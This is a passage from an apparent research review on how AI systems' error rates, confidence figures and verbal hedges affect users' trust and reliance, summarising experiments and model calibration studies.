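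The words were vaguer than the numbers. The unemployment range extended only about 5% on either side of the estimate, and someone who read "somewhat higher or lower" could easily have imagined a wider one. People may therefore have trusted the figure less because they thought it was less accurate, not because the uncertainty was described in words.

This explanation fits the third experiment less well. Its news article reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, or 85% below and above that figure. Readers are unlikely to have taken "somewhat higher or lower" to mean a wider range than that, yet the verbal statement significantly lowered trust in the figure and the range did not. Writing the same interval as "±99,000" also lowered trust. The format of the numbers may therefore affect trust too, although a significant result for one format and a non-significant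 result for another do not prove that their effects differ.

Some words had no effect. Readers thought the figure for the fall no less certain when the article gave it as "an estimated 116,000" than when it left out "estimated". The word is so common in news reports that people may no longer notice it. If "AI can make mistakes" has become equally familiar, that would help explain why Spearing and colleagues found no effect of ChatGPT's notice.

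In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a live article on the BBC News website saw an unemployment rate given as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as the estimate with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the rate seem slightly less certain and did not significantly affect trust. No version included the full verbal statement, so the experiment did not repeat the comparison that had produced the largest differences.

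These results favour numbers if the aim is to be open about uncertainty and keep people's trust. But participants did not have to make decisions based on the figures, so it is unknown whether those who read a range would have used them more sensibly. If users already trust a chatbot too much, a disclosure format that leaves their trust intact may be the wrong one.

### Words that imply a recommendation

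Suppose an assistant has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. Its developer could write that there is "some chance" the answer is right, or that this is "doubtful". Readers tend to take both phrases to mean a low probability, but "some chance" draws attention to the possibility that the answer is right, and "doubtful" to the possibility that it is wrong. Psychologists call this property directionality. A user who reads "some chance" may try the answer, while one who reads "doubtful" may look elsewhere.

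Teigen and Brun found that numerical probabilities, even low ones, tend to draw attention to the event happening. "A 20% chance of rising" can therefore sound mildly encouraging about a stock, while "unlikely to rise" sounds like advice not to buy it.

The 2019 experiments tested whether this affects an adviser's credibility. Jenkins, Harris and Lark had already found that when an improbable event happened, forecasters who had given it a 20% chance kept more credibility than those who had called it unlikely. People might prefer forecasters who use numbers, or "unlikely" might be clearer advice, which makes the forecaster look worse when the advice turns out badly. Both explanations predict the same result when an improbable event happens, and Jenkins, Harris and Lark had studied only forecasts that failed.

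The new experiments therefore included forecasts that succeeded. The first had 258 participants and the second had 601. Participants imagined following the adviser's forecast, learned whether they were richer or poorer as a result, and rated the adviser's accuracy, how much they would trust the adviser in future, and how much credit or blame the adviser deserved.

When the adviser gave the stock a low chance of rising, participants found the adviser more credible for using a number if the stock then rose (*d* = 0.96 in the first experiment and 0.80 in the second), and for saying "unlikely" if it did not (*d* = 0.80 and 0.46). When the adviser forecast that a rise was probable, so that numbers and words both suggested a rise, the format made no significant difference. These results do not fit a general preference for numbers, which would have made the adviser who used them more credible in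 every case.

Participants in the second experiment also rated numerical forecasts as clearer about the probability than about what to do, and "unlikely" as clearer about what to do. Their opinion of the adviser depended mostly on whether the advice implied by the forecast had turned out well. Once the researchers accounted for that, the numerical distance between forecast and outcome had almost no correlation with the adviser's credibility.

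A developer whose chatbot is wrong 20% of the time could describe its answers as "unlikely to be wrong". If the forecasting results carry over, users would take this as advice to rely on the answers, and the developer would lose more credibility over each error than if it had given the figure. "Wrong 20% of the time" and "it can make mistakes" both draw attention to the errors, though only the first gives a rate. This shared emphasis may be one reason why the two kinds of disclosure had such similar effects in Vicente and Matute's experiments. For a figure to draw attention to the right answers instead, the developer would have to use success framing and give the percentage of answers that are right.

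The experiments used imaginary investments and a single forecast from each adviser. People who use a chatbot every day see many correct answers between the wrong ones, so they might not hold one failure against the developer for long.

### Precise and rounded figures

Research by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) suggests that people can take a precise number as a sign of expertise. According to Budescu and Wallsten (1995), this stops being true if the precision seems unwarranted. Numbers can also help credibility when they are imprecise. In the studies by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, forecasters who gave a range of 10% to 30% kept their credibility better than those who used words, as did forecasters who gave exactly 20%.

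A precise error rate for an AI system is often unwarranted. A developer who finds 10 errors in 60 test questions can report an error rate of 16.7%, but the 95% confidence interval for so small a test runs from about 9% to 28%. "About one in six" sounds less precise than "16.7%" and is easier to picture. The developer could also give the interval, and van der Bles and colleagues' results suggest that adding a range to the main figure would reduce trust only slightly. Rounding can make a figure less accurate, as it did when Vicente and Matute's 20% slightly overstated how often their AI was wrong.

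It is unclear whether users of an AI system would respond differently to "16.7%" and "about one in six". If the decimal made the developer look expert, users might accept more of the system's answers, which is not the purpose of publishing an error rate.

### Certainty figures and written reasons

In *Are numerical or verbal explanations of AI the key to appropriate user reliance*, Papenkordt, Ngonga Ngomo and Thommes (2025) gave 441 people ten difficult classification tasks. One group worked alone. The others received an AI's advice by itself, with a number showing the AI's certainty, with an explanation in words, or with both. The AI's advice on the fourth task was deliberately wrong.

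The figures helped people notice uncertainty and errors, but people followed the advice much less than the stated certainty warranted. The verbal explanations made people follow the advice more and raised the risk that they would follow it when it was wrong. People who received both relied on the AI even more, whether or not it was right.

The verbal explanations differed from the certainty figures in content as well as format, so these results don't establish that numbers protect people and words mislead them. A certainty figure is an estimate of how likely the advice is to be right, whereas an explanation gives reasons to believe it, and an AI that is only 60% certain can still produce persuasive reasons. A short phrase such as "fairly certain" might have affected people much as the figure did. The findings on error detection may also partly depend on the task in which the researchers planted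 the mistake.

Papenkordt and colleagues found that receiving both the figure and the explanation increased people's blind trust. This result is the most relevant to chatbots, which usually give reasons whether or not users ask for them. If it also holds for chatbots, an error rate may do less to curb blind trust in them than it did in experiments where the AI produced only a label.

### What people think "85% confident" means

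*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) combined interviews, a survey and a large experiment on how to present a chatbot's confidence and sources.

In one interview study, eight Americans aged 16 to 29, who all used AI at least weekly, saw mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a drug's side effects. The mock-ups showed the chatbot's confidence as a label, a percentage or a phrase. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, and most preferred percentages, which seemed more exact. But the interviewees did not agree on what the percentages measured.

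| What the user takes "85% confident" to mean | What the user would then need to check |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | Whether the answer as a whole is right |
| 85% of the answer is accurate | Which parts are wrong |
| 85% of the answer comes from the cited source | Whether the source is reliable, and where the rest came from |
| The AI has already checked the answer | Nothing |

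Several interviewees switched between meanings during a single interview. The last meaning in the table, which one interviewee gave for high confidence, is the most dangerous because it leads users to treat a warning that the answer might be wrong as a reason not to check it. Some other interviewees thought percentages were vague because nothing on the screen explained how the chatbot had arrived at them.

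Interviewees expected to forgive a wrong answer that came with low confidence. One said they would at least have understood that the answer was uncertain. Another said that a wrong answer given with high confidence would make them very angry, and that they would probably not use AI again. These were a few young people's reactions to imagined failures.

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least monthly. Most thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health (79%), legal matters (77%) or money (72%), compared with 42% for role-playing and games. But asking a chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online, read the chatbot's sources or looked at what others had written. Only 14 of the 1,000 always verified answers, and 39 never did. About four fifths had received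 at least one inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days, so just telling users that chatbots make mistakes would tell most of them nothing new.

### Labels, percentages and sources compared

The experiment had 5,151 participants, again American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of the blood-pressure drug labetalol. Some participants saw a wrong answer. The wrong answer about labetalol, for instance, gave doses of up to 7,400 milligrams a day, compared with a maximum of 2,400 in the correct one.

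The screenshots came in six versions:

- the answer alone
- a small label reading high or low confidence
- the same words in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of the chatbot's sources
- the icons with a sentence in confident or doubtful language, such as a remark that plant experts agreed

The researchers displayed high and low confidence levels with both right and wrong answers, so the levels did not indicate which answers were right.

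Before learning whether the answer was right, people trusted the chatbot most when they saw the small label, followed by the source icons. Trust was lower with percentages, but the differences were small (*d* = 0.13 and 0.16), and neither words nor numbers differed significantly from showing no indicator. The comparison between labels and percentages is the cleanest test of format in an AI setting, because both were brief and neither gave reasons. But the test is imperfect, because some people who read "low confidence" may have imagined a figure well above 30%.

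The small label also left people with a better impression of the chatbot than the bubble did (*d* = 0.13), although the words were the same. This effect was about as large as the effect on trust of replacing the phrase with a percentage.

High confidence raised people's ratings of the answer's accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. The increase was about the same for right and wrong answers and did not differ detectably between formats. Such a small increase is surprising for the percentages, because 85% and 30% are far apart. Even the low-confidence answers scored above the middle of the scale, although 30% means an answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

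Confident or doubtful language appeared only together with source icons, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. People who saw both rated the chatbot highest for helping them evaluate the answer, at 3.50 compared with 3.34 for the bubble.

Then the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points if it was right and fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong. This feedback outweighed the effect of how the chatbot had presented the answer, and the differences between the six versions were no longer significant.

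The displays still affected how far trust fell. The drop was 0.57 points after high confidence and 0.41 after low, averaged over right and wrong answers. Warren and colleagues conclude that people judge confident errors harshly, and suggest that chatbots should be cautious about expressing confidence. This may be good advice, but the drop was larger partly because high confidence had first raised people's opinion of the chatbot. Their trust had further to fall, and they did not necessarily end up trusting it less.

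The experiment measured participants' impressions but didn't ask them to make any decisions, so it doesn't show how they would act on a chatbot's answers. A person who rates a chatbot's accuracy 3.6 out of 5 might or might not look up the dose before taking a drug.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But...*, measured decisions. They asked 404 people eight hard medical questions with yes-or-no answers and let them use any sources they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In one of these groups, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The last group saw the same answers without hedges.

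Participants' accuracy was 63.9% when the AI used no hedges and 72.8% when it used first-person hedges, a significant improvement. With impersonal hedges it was 67.9%, not significantly better than with no hedges. People who had no AI got 74.2% right, so they would have gained nothing from using this AI, even with hedges. However, the AI was wrong half the time, which makes this a severe test.

The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no clue to whether an answer was right and could help only by prompting people to check. The next table shows how often people's final answers matched the AI's or, for the group without AI, how often people reached the same answer on their own.

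| Group and type of answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 35% |
| AI without hedges | 89% | 67% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92% | 56% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89% | 48% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83% | 52% |

Both hedges reduced agreement with wrong answers more than agreement with right ones. Wariness alone could produce this pattern, even if people got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because nearly everyone accepted the right answers to begin with. Converting the percentages to d′, a measure of that ability, gives about 1.26 for answers without a hedge and 1.29 for hedged ones in the first-person group, practically no change. In the impersonal group, d′ falls from about 1.18 to 0.91. These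 are rough calculations from estimated averages, but they suggest that a hedge on a particular answer mainly made people less willing to accept it.

The hedges are still useful when an AI is wrong half the time and people accept two thirds of its wrong answers, because greater wariness is then an improvement. With a more accurate AI, the same hedges could do harm, because there would be more right answers for people to reject.

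Kim and colleagues argue that the wording matters, because only the first-person hedges significantly improved accuracy overall. However, the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly in accuracy or in agreement with the AI. People did want to use the system less after seeing first-person hedges (an average of 2.91 out of 5) than after seeing impersonal ones (3.36).

Participants' explanations suggest why. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the uncertainty to limitations of the AI, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. Developers writing a general notice can likewise attribute errors to the product ("This assistant makes mistakes") or to the subject ("medical questions are often hard to answer"). The second wording would probably be better for business, but it gives users less reason to check the assistant's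 answers against another source.

Kim and colleagues did not test a numerical version, so their experiment does not show whether "60% confident" would have worked better than either hedge.

### Whether numbers make people think harder

The experiments that compared numbers with words give only indirect evidence of whether people thought carefully or relied on cues. None of them used the methods that separate the two, such as varying the quality of the evidence behind a figure or having people list their thoughts.

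Van der Bles and colleagues' second experiment varied the size of the uncertainty. Some people read a range half as wide as the original and others one twice as wide. In the verbal versions, the figure could be "slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower. Size made no significant difference to perceived uncertainty (*p* = .055) and only a small one to trust, which did not fall steadily as the uncertainty grew. Anyone who thought carefully about the numbers should have found the figure much less certain with the widest range than with the narrowest, so people seem to have reacted mainly to being told that there was uncertainty.

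Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that readers could not tell whether a range was wide or narrow without something to compare it with. This is plausible for the numbers, but "slightly" and "a lot" can be understood without a comparison. The effect of size also did not differ significantly between words and numbers, which is evidence against the idea that numbers in particular make people reason about amounts.

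Papenkordt and colleagues found that certainty figures helped people notice errors. This looks more like careful thought, but people could also have been following a simple rule, such as rejecting any advice with a low figure. In a follow-up with 151 new participants, Papenkordt and colleagues let people ask for the verbal explanation instead of always showing it, and about half never asked. Having the option made people slower to decide but did not consistently help them detect errors. Slower decisions are therefore weak evidence that people are thinking in a way that helps.

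Verbal hedges can also prompt people to make more effort. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw impersonal hedges spent an average of 2.23 minutes on questions where the AI hedged and 1.84 minutes on the others. In the first-person group, the share who said they had done their own internet search rose from 23% to 34% when the AI hedged. Looking for more evidence is not the same as examining an argument closely, but it is more active than simply reacting to a cue, which suggests that words as well as figures can make people think.

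Warren and colleagues varied the topic, which might have tested whether the displays work differently when the stakes are higher, since people are supposed to think more in those cases. Participants were more sceptical of the medical answer, but the topic did not significantly change how the displays affected perceived accuracy. Participants were not going to take labetalol themselves, so the medical question may not have felt more important than the plant question.

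Experiments designed to address the question are still only planned. Shipton, Hartley and colleagues (2026) propose three in *Believing the Machine*, based on the elaboration likelihood model and using ChatGPT-style answers. The first would vary how confidence is framed and formatted, the second how elaborate the answers are, and the third both how accurate they are and how confident they sound. The researchers would record biometric responses and trust ratings. Biometrics may show when people are paying attention or aroused, but not whether they understand why an answer is wrong, so the experiments would be more informative if they also varied the quality of the arguments.

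The theory that numbers lead to careful thought and words to shortcuts has little support so far. The differences found in these experiments have more ordinary explanations. A range gives readers more information than "somewhat higher or lower", "unlikely" implies advice that "20%" does not, and written reasons persuade people in a way that a percentage cannot. To isolate the effect of format, researchers will first have to make the numerical and verbal versions match in these respects.

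### From messages about one answer to advance notices

Most of these messages concerned a single answer or statistic, whereas advance disclosure concerns a whole system. The findings about language should apply best to advance disclosure. People will disagree about what "usually right" means wherever they read it, and "unlikely to be wrong" will still sound like encouragement at the start of a conversation.

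An error rate avoids some of the confusion that Warren and colleagues found. "Wrong on 20 of 100 test questions" counts answers, so users are less likely to think the system has already checked them. But someone who receives a long answer might still suppose that four fifths of it is right, when it could be entirely right or wrong in its main point.

The effects on particular answers are less likely to carry over to a notice about the whole system, which cannot single out an answer to check. Such a notice has to change how people treat answers in general, and there is a hint in Kim and colleagues' results that this can happen. People in the first-person group agreed with 56% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 67% in both the impersonal group and the group that never saw hedges. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers may have made the first-person group more careful with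 the rest. The researchers did not test the difference between the groups, and the hedges kept appearing throughout the task, so a single notice at the start might have less effect.

Telling users a system's overall error rate may reduce the effect of showing them a confidence figure for each answer. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* cites a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin, in which confidence percentages had limited effects on reliance when people also knew the model's overall accuracy. Users may focus on the overall figure and pay less attention to the figures for individual answers.

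It is also unclear how long an advance notice would keep affecting users once they had seen some answers. The effects of Warren and colleagues' displays disappeared as soon as people learned whether the one answer they had seen was right. In Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiments, the influence of a stated accuracy shrank after feedback but did not always vanish. In both studies, participants learned directly whether the system was right. Chatbot users often never find out that an answer was wrong, so their first impression of the system may last longer than in these studies.

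To compare words and numbers fairly, researchers could first ask each participant what error rate a phrase such as "sometimes wrong" suggests. Some weeks later, before participants use an AI system, the researchers could give half of them that phrase and the other half the figure they had each named, then record which of the system's right and wrong answers each participant accepts. Any difference between the groups could not come from one group expecting more errors than the other.

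## Calibration studies of stated confidence and known weaknesses

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers set the system's error rate, so they could choose how accurate the stated figure was. The developer of a real chatbot has to measure its error rate or rely on the model's own estimate of its confidence, and either figure could be wrong. Calibration studies compare such figures with how often the system is right. Researchers can test users' confidence the same way, by asking how likely they think each answer is to be right and then counting how many are.

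### Of the answers marked 70%, how many are right?

If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it marks "70%" are right. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found a model far from well calibrated on research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, they had an OpenAI model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, list 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model estimated its chance of success on each and then spent about three weeks trying. The table covers the 87 problems that turned out to be clearly stated and still open when the model made its estimates.

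| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model solved nine open problems, but its estimates implied it would solve about 54. It solved three of the 17 problems it rated in the seventies. Part of the overconfidence may come from how the list was made. The model kept only problems with a high estimate, and these will tend to be the ones it had overestimated. A model whose estimates were right on average across all conjectures could therefore still look overconfident on this list.

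The model solved 24% of the problems it had rated at 75% or more, and 7% of the rest. A mathematician could therefore use its estimates to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

### Right on average and wrong about each answer

Conversely, a confidence figure can be perfectly calibrated without helping users tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give the example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. An accurate system-wide error rate has the same limitation, because it doesn't show which answers are wrong.

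Users can judge a system's average accuracy correctly and still misjudge every answer. Suppose an assistant gives ten answers, five of them right, and a user believes the five wrong ones and rejects the five right ones. The user would correctly say that the assistant is right half of the time, and so would appear perfectly calibrated in a survey that measured only perceived overall accuracy.

Researchers often measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with the AUROC, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect separation. It was 0.71 for the conjectures. According to Yona and colleagues, published values for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85.

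In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71 and a 25% error rate, Yona and colleagues found that a model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%. They suggest that models should express doubt instead of withholding answers, so that the right answers remain available. But a user who ignored every doubtful answer would lose just as many right ones, so the benefit depends on users checking the doubtful answers.

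Yona and colleagues also want a model's wording to match its internal uncertainty, so that "I am confident" means it would probably give the same answer if asked again. A model can meet this standard even when its answer is false, so the standard would not protect users from an error that the model repeats every time.

### How accurately models state their confidence

The conjectures were an extreme test because nobody knew the answers and the model had to predict its success before starting. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models a more ordinary test of 200 multiple-choice questions. These covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts unavailable to a model, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. For each question, the model gave an answer and a probability that the answer was right.

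The researchers ranked the models by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, scored 0.367. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

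However, the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a poor score doesn't prove poor calibration. A model that was right 60% of the time and always stated 60% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but it would score 0.24, worse than the random guesser. An overconfident model that was right 90% of the time but always stated 100% confidence would score 0.10, better than any model in the study.

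After accounting for accuracy, the volunteer's confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's did. The model got 82.7% of the questions right and the volunteer 70.5%. If each had given that percentage as their confidence on every question, they would have scored about 0.143 and 0.208. The model's actual ratings improved on this by about 0.04 and the volunteer's by about 0.10. This is one person's result, and the volunteer could look things up.

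Claude Opus 4.6 stated too little confidence on all four kinds of question, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stated far too much about spatial reasoning and the wording of books. Larger models were generally better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Developers therefore cannot assume that an accurate confidence display will stay accurate after a model update. A published error rate has the advantage that developers can measure it by counting errors on a test, without relying on the model's stated confidence.

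### What users think the model knows

Even when a model is fairly well calibrated, its users can misjudge how likely its answers are to be right, because they usually see its prose and not its confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured the gap between model confidence and user confidence in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), with 301 Americans and three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o). They took each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants read the questions with the models' answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

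| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of users' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Users' estimates were only slightly better than guesswork, although the models' internal confidence contained useful information about which answers were wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, users also overestimated the models' accuracy. The sample may explain some of this, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right. Someone who knew roughly how well the model did on ordinary questions would have overestimated it here. The sample does not explain why users were so poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

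Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without helping them judge whether it was right. In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and had the models begin with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People were more confident in answers that began with surer wording. When the researchers selected only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, users' estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better.

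But users' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most knew little about the subjects, so they could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing a better one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions.

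### Whether users notice a false confidence figure

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effects of an AI displaying too much or too little confidence. In their first experiment, 126 people guessed which of three cities a photograph came from, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

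| Average stated confidence | AI advice adopted | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points | Participants who noticed the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 | 29% |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 | – |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 | 26% |

When the AI's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by only ten points, people lost around 40% of the benefit of having the AI. They relied on more wrong advice when the figures were too high and rejected more correct advice when the figures were too low. Only about a quarter noticed the mismatch, fewer than if they had chosen at random between "too high", "too low" and "accurate". Nobody told them which answers were right, so they had little evidence to judge by.

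A second experiment, with another 126 people, gave participants that information. In a practice phase, they learned whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, whether each answer was right, and how the AI had done overall. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, and people with the overconfident AI relied less on its wrong advice. But they also rejected more of its right advice, and their results were no better than in the first experiment. Participants trusted the miscalibrated AI's predictions less than people in the first experiment had, although the predictions were just as accurate.

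The second experiment combined a statement about the AI's calibration with feedback on its answers, so we cannot tell which made people more distrustful. Still, it suggests that a notice such as "this assistant is overconfident" would be a poor substitute for correcting the confidence figures. In principle, a developer who finds that a model solves 18% of the problems for which it states 70–79% confidence can easily display 18% instead. This corrects the calibration but adds no information about which answers are wrong, because answers that had the same stated confidence before the correction still do afterwards.

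### When the figure is true and users know it

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, calibrated GPT-4o's confidence figures before showing them to participants. They asked the model whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, grouped its answers by raw confidence, and replaced each raw figure with the share of statements in the group that were true. They explained that the resulting probabilities were calibrated and tested whether participants understood this. The 1,501 people in the first stage each assessed 30 statements, could search the web, and earned more for accurate answers.

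Participants got 73.5% right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true near 50%, they did better than the AI, getting 62% right. When it put the chance below about 33% or above about 69%, they did worse than the AI because they overruled it too often.

People can underrespond to a figure because they doubt it or because they think too highly of their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues found that the reason was mostly overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. The researchers also modelled how participants combined their own information with the AI's. They found that participants gave about the right weight to the AI's figure and too much to their own view. The model assumes that everybody updates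 their beliefs in the same way, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. A 2023 study by Agarwal and other colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, that people underrated the AI's information. The new result does support what He and colleagues suspected in the loan experiment, that people underuse accurate systems because they overestimate themselves.

The figures also changed how hard people worked. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI's rating was most uncertain. Spending less time is sensible if the rating is accurate, because there is little left to find out. In a second stage, people who saw the AI's probabilities used outside sources less and took less time, by roughly a tenth, than people who did not see them, but they were more accurate (72.3% compared with 68.9%). If the model were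 overconfident, people would make the same saving in effort on answers that needed checking.

A coarser display worked just as well. When participants saw only one of three probabilities, corresponding to "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", they got 72.5% right. Accuracy was highest, at 74.9%, when the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided only the uncertain ones. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) proves that, in such a division, whatever assigns the cases must be calibrated well enough to identify where the person is the better judge and where the model is. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, people would add almost nothing to accuracy on this task.

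### Uncertainty by word, by step and by answer

Each statement in that experiment was either true or false, but a chatbot's reply may contain a dozen claims, some much less reliable than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether it helps to show users which parts of an answer are uncertain. They gave 192 Americans eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The second group also saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, the third a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and the fourth the uncertain words shaded in red. Everyone could open the model's links or search the web.

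Shading individual words raised people's agreement with the AI from 67.4% for the answers alone to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so the shading seems to have made people more willing to accept answers without helping them tell which were right. Perhaps they took the unshaded words to be verified. The shading was based on the probability the model assigned to each next word, which can be high even in a false sentence.

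By contrast, people who saw the diagram checked answers less, and their agreement did not change significantly. They opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people assess an answer's reliability without leaving the page. If so, it replaced an independent check with the model's scores for its own reliability, which the researchers had not selected for accuracy.

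The single score did not significantly reduce checking. None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% with the single score to 65.7% with no uncertainty information. The experiment can't isolate the effect of detail, because the three displays also differed in how they looked and how the researchers obtained the scores. But the results don't support the idea that more detailed uncertainty information makes people more careful.

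### Telling users where a system errs

A developer may know that a system does badly on certain kinds of question without having a reliable confidence figure for each answer. Disclosing those weaknesses would be more specific than giving a single error rate but less specific than scoring every answer. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Beyond Predictions* with a model that predicted whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. They trained a second, simpler model to find patterns in the first one's mistakes. This second model grouped people with similar characteristics, so the display could show the main model's accuracy "for similar individuals" with each prediction, beside its overall accuracy of 80%.

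The study had 272 participants in five groups. Each participant made 40 predictions after ten practice ones, and learned after every decision whether it was right.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement beforehand that the AI was 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

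Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and both narrowly beat the 80% they would have scored by copying the AI. People who learned the overall accuracy followed the AI more than people who saw only its predictions, but gained little from it. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers recruited the group without AI separately rather than assigning people to it at random. The difference between the confidence group and the group that knew only the overall accuracy is about 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold for significance.

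Behzad and colleagues also arranged for half of the AI's mistakes to come with misleadingly high figures. People who saw the AI's confidence or its accuracy for similar people followed it more often on those mistakes than people who saw only its prediction. They followed it less often on the mistakes where low figures correctly indicated a weakness.

Behzad and colleagues also cite Rechkemmer and Yin's 2022 experiment, in which a model's stated confidence affected how accurate people thought it was and how willing they were to follow it. Stated figures may have less effect once people have seen how a system performs, as stated accuracy did in the speed-dating experiments.

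Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, compared the effects of what people learned beforehand and what they then saw. They recruited 418 people in the UK to assess an AI's predictions about skin lesions. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the result. One group began with no examples. Three others first saw either two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's prediction drastically. Each participant then received one of five sets of 15 cases and rated their trust in each prediction and its likely accuracy.

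The researchers compared these ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. After adjusting for differences between participants, they found that the group that knew about the limitation differed significantly from the group without examples on three of the six measures for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. Ventura and colleagues describe the differences as inconsistent. It is doubtful that the warning caused them, because the warned group had also seen examples. The fairer comparison is with people who saw the same mixture of examples without a warning, and the researchers found no significant difference between those two groups. After the same adjustments, they also found no effect of the disclosures on a general trust questionnaire.

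The set of cases people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far their trust was from the AI's performance, while the disclosures added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people respond to the quality of the predictions they see, but there may be a simpler explanation. The set accounted for only 6% of the variation in trust itself, which averaged about 70%. If people gave similar ratings whichever set they saw, differences in the AI's performance alone would make those with an accurate set look well calibrated and those with a poor one look overtrusting.

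The researchers also did not find that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but they could not test this properly because their attempt to model it over time failed. Participants never saw the correct diagnoses, so they could look at 15 predictions, several of them wrong, and finish with no better idea of the AI's error rate than at the start.

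## Experiments on what users do after the AI has erred

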